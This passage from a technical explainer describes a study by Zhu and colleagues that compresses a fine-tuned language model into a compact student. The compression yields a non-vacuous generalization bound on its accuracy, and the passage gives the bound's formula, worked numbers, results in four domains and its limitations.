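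They then apply the union bound with prior weights that depend on length. If C bits are enough to describe how the trained model differs from the original, its prior weight is roughly 2^(−C). Suppose there are m training prompts, and the analyst estimates accuracy from r responses to each of m₀ randomly chosen ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

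(1 + 1/√r) √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(3/δ)) / (2m)) + √(log(3/δ) / (2m₀)).

The formula does not depend on how the policy is trained, so a learner can search a large class and the complexity penalty will depend only on the length of the final description. Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher model without tight limits on the number of trainable weights. They then train a student to imitate it by adjusting only a few numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. On average, the student's changes take up about 1/14,800 as much space as the teacher's.

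For a 5,000-bit description, with 456,285 mathematics prompts, 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts and 95 per cent confidence, the formula subtracts a penalty of 0.09. With 2.5 million prompts for writing database queries, the penalty is 0.05. A description 14,800 times as long would raise the penalty on the mathematics prompts to about 8.5, making the bound vacuous.

Zhu and colleagues tested four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average. For a smaller model with 2 billion weights and a standard compact update, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the model's accuracy before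 training.

The guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and it covers only the compressed student, not the better teacher. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing reward. A fresh test set gives a tighter guarantee if one is available. With 4,096 new prompts and one response to each, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the accuracy of any fixed model, including the teacher, to within 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence. The compression bound is therefore most useful when checked examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing.
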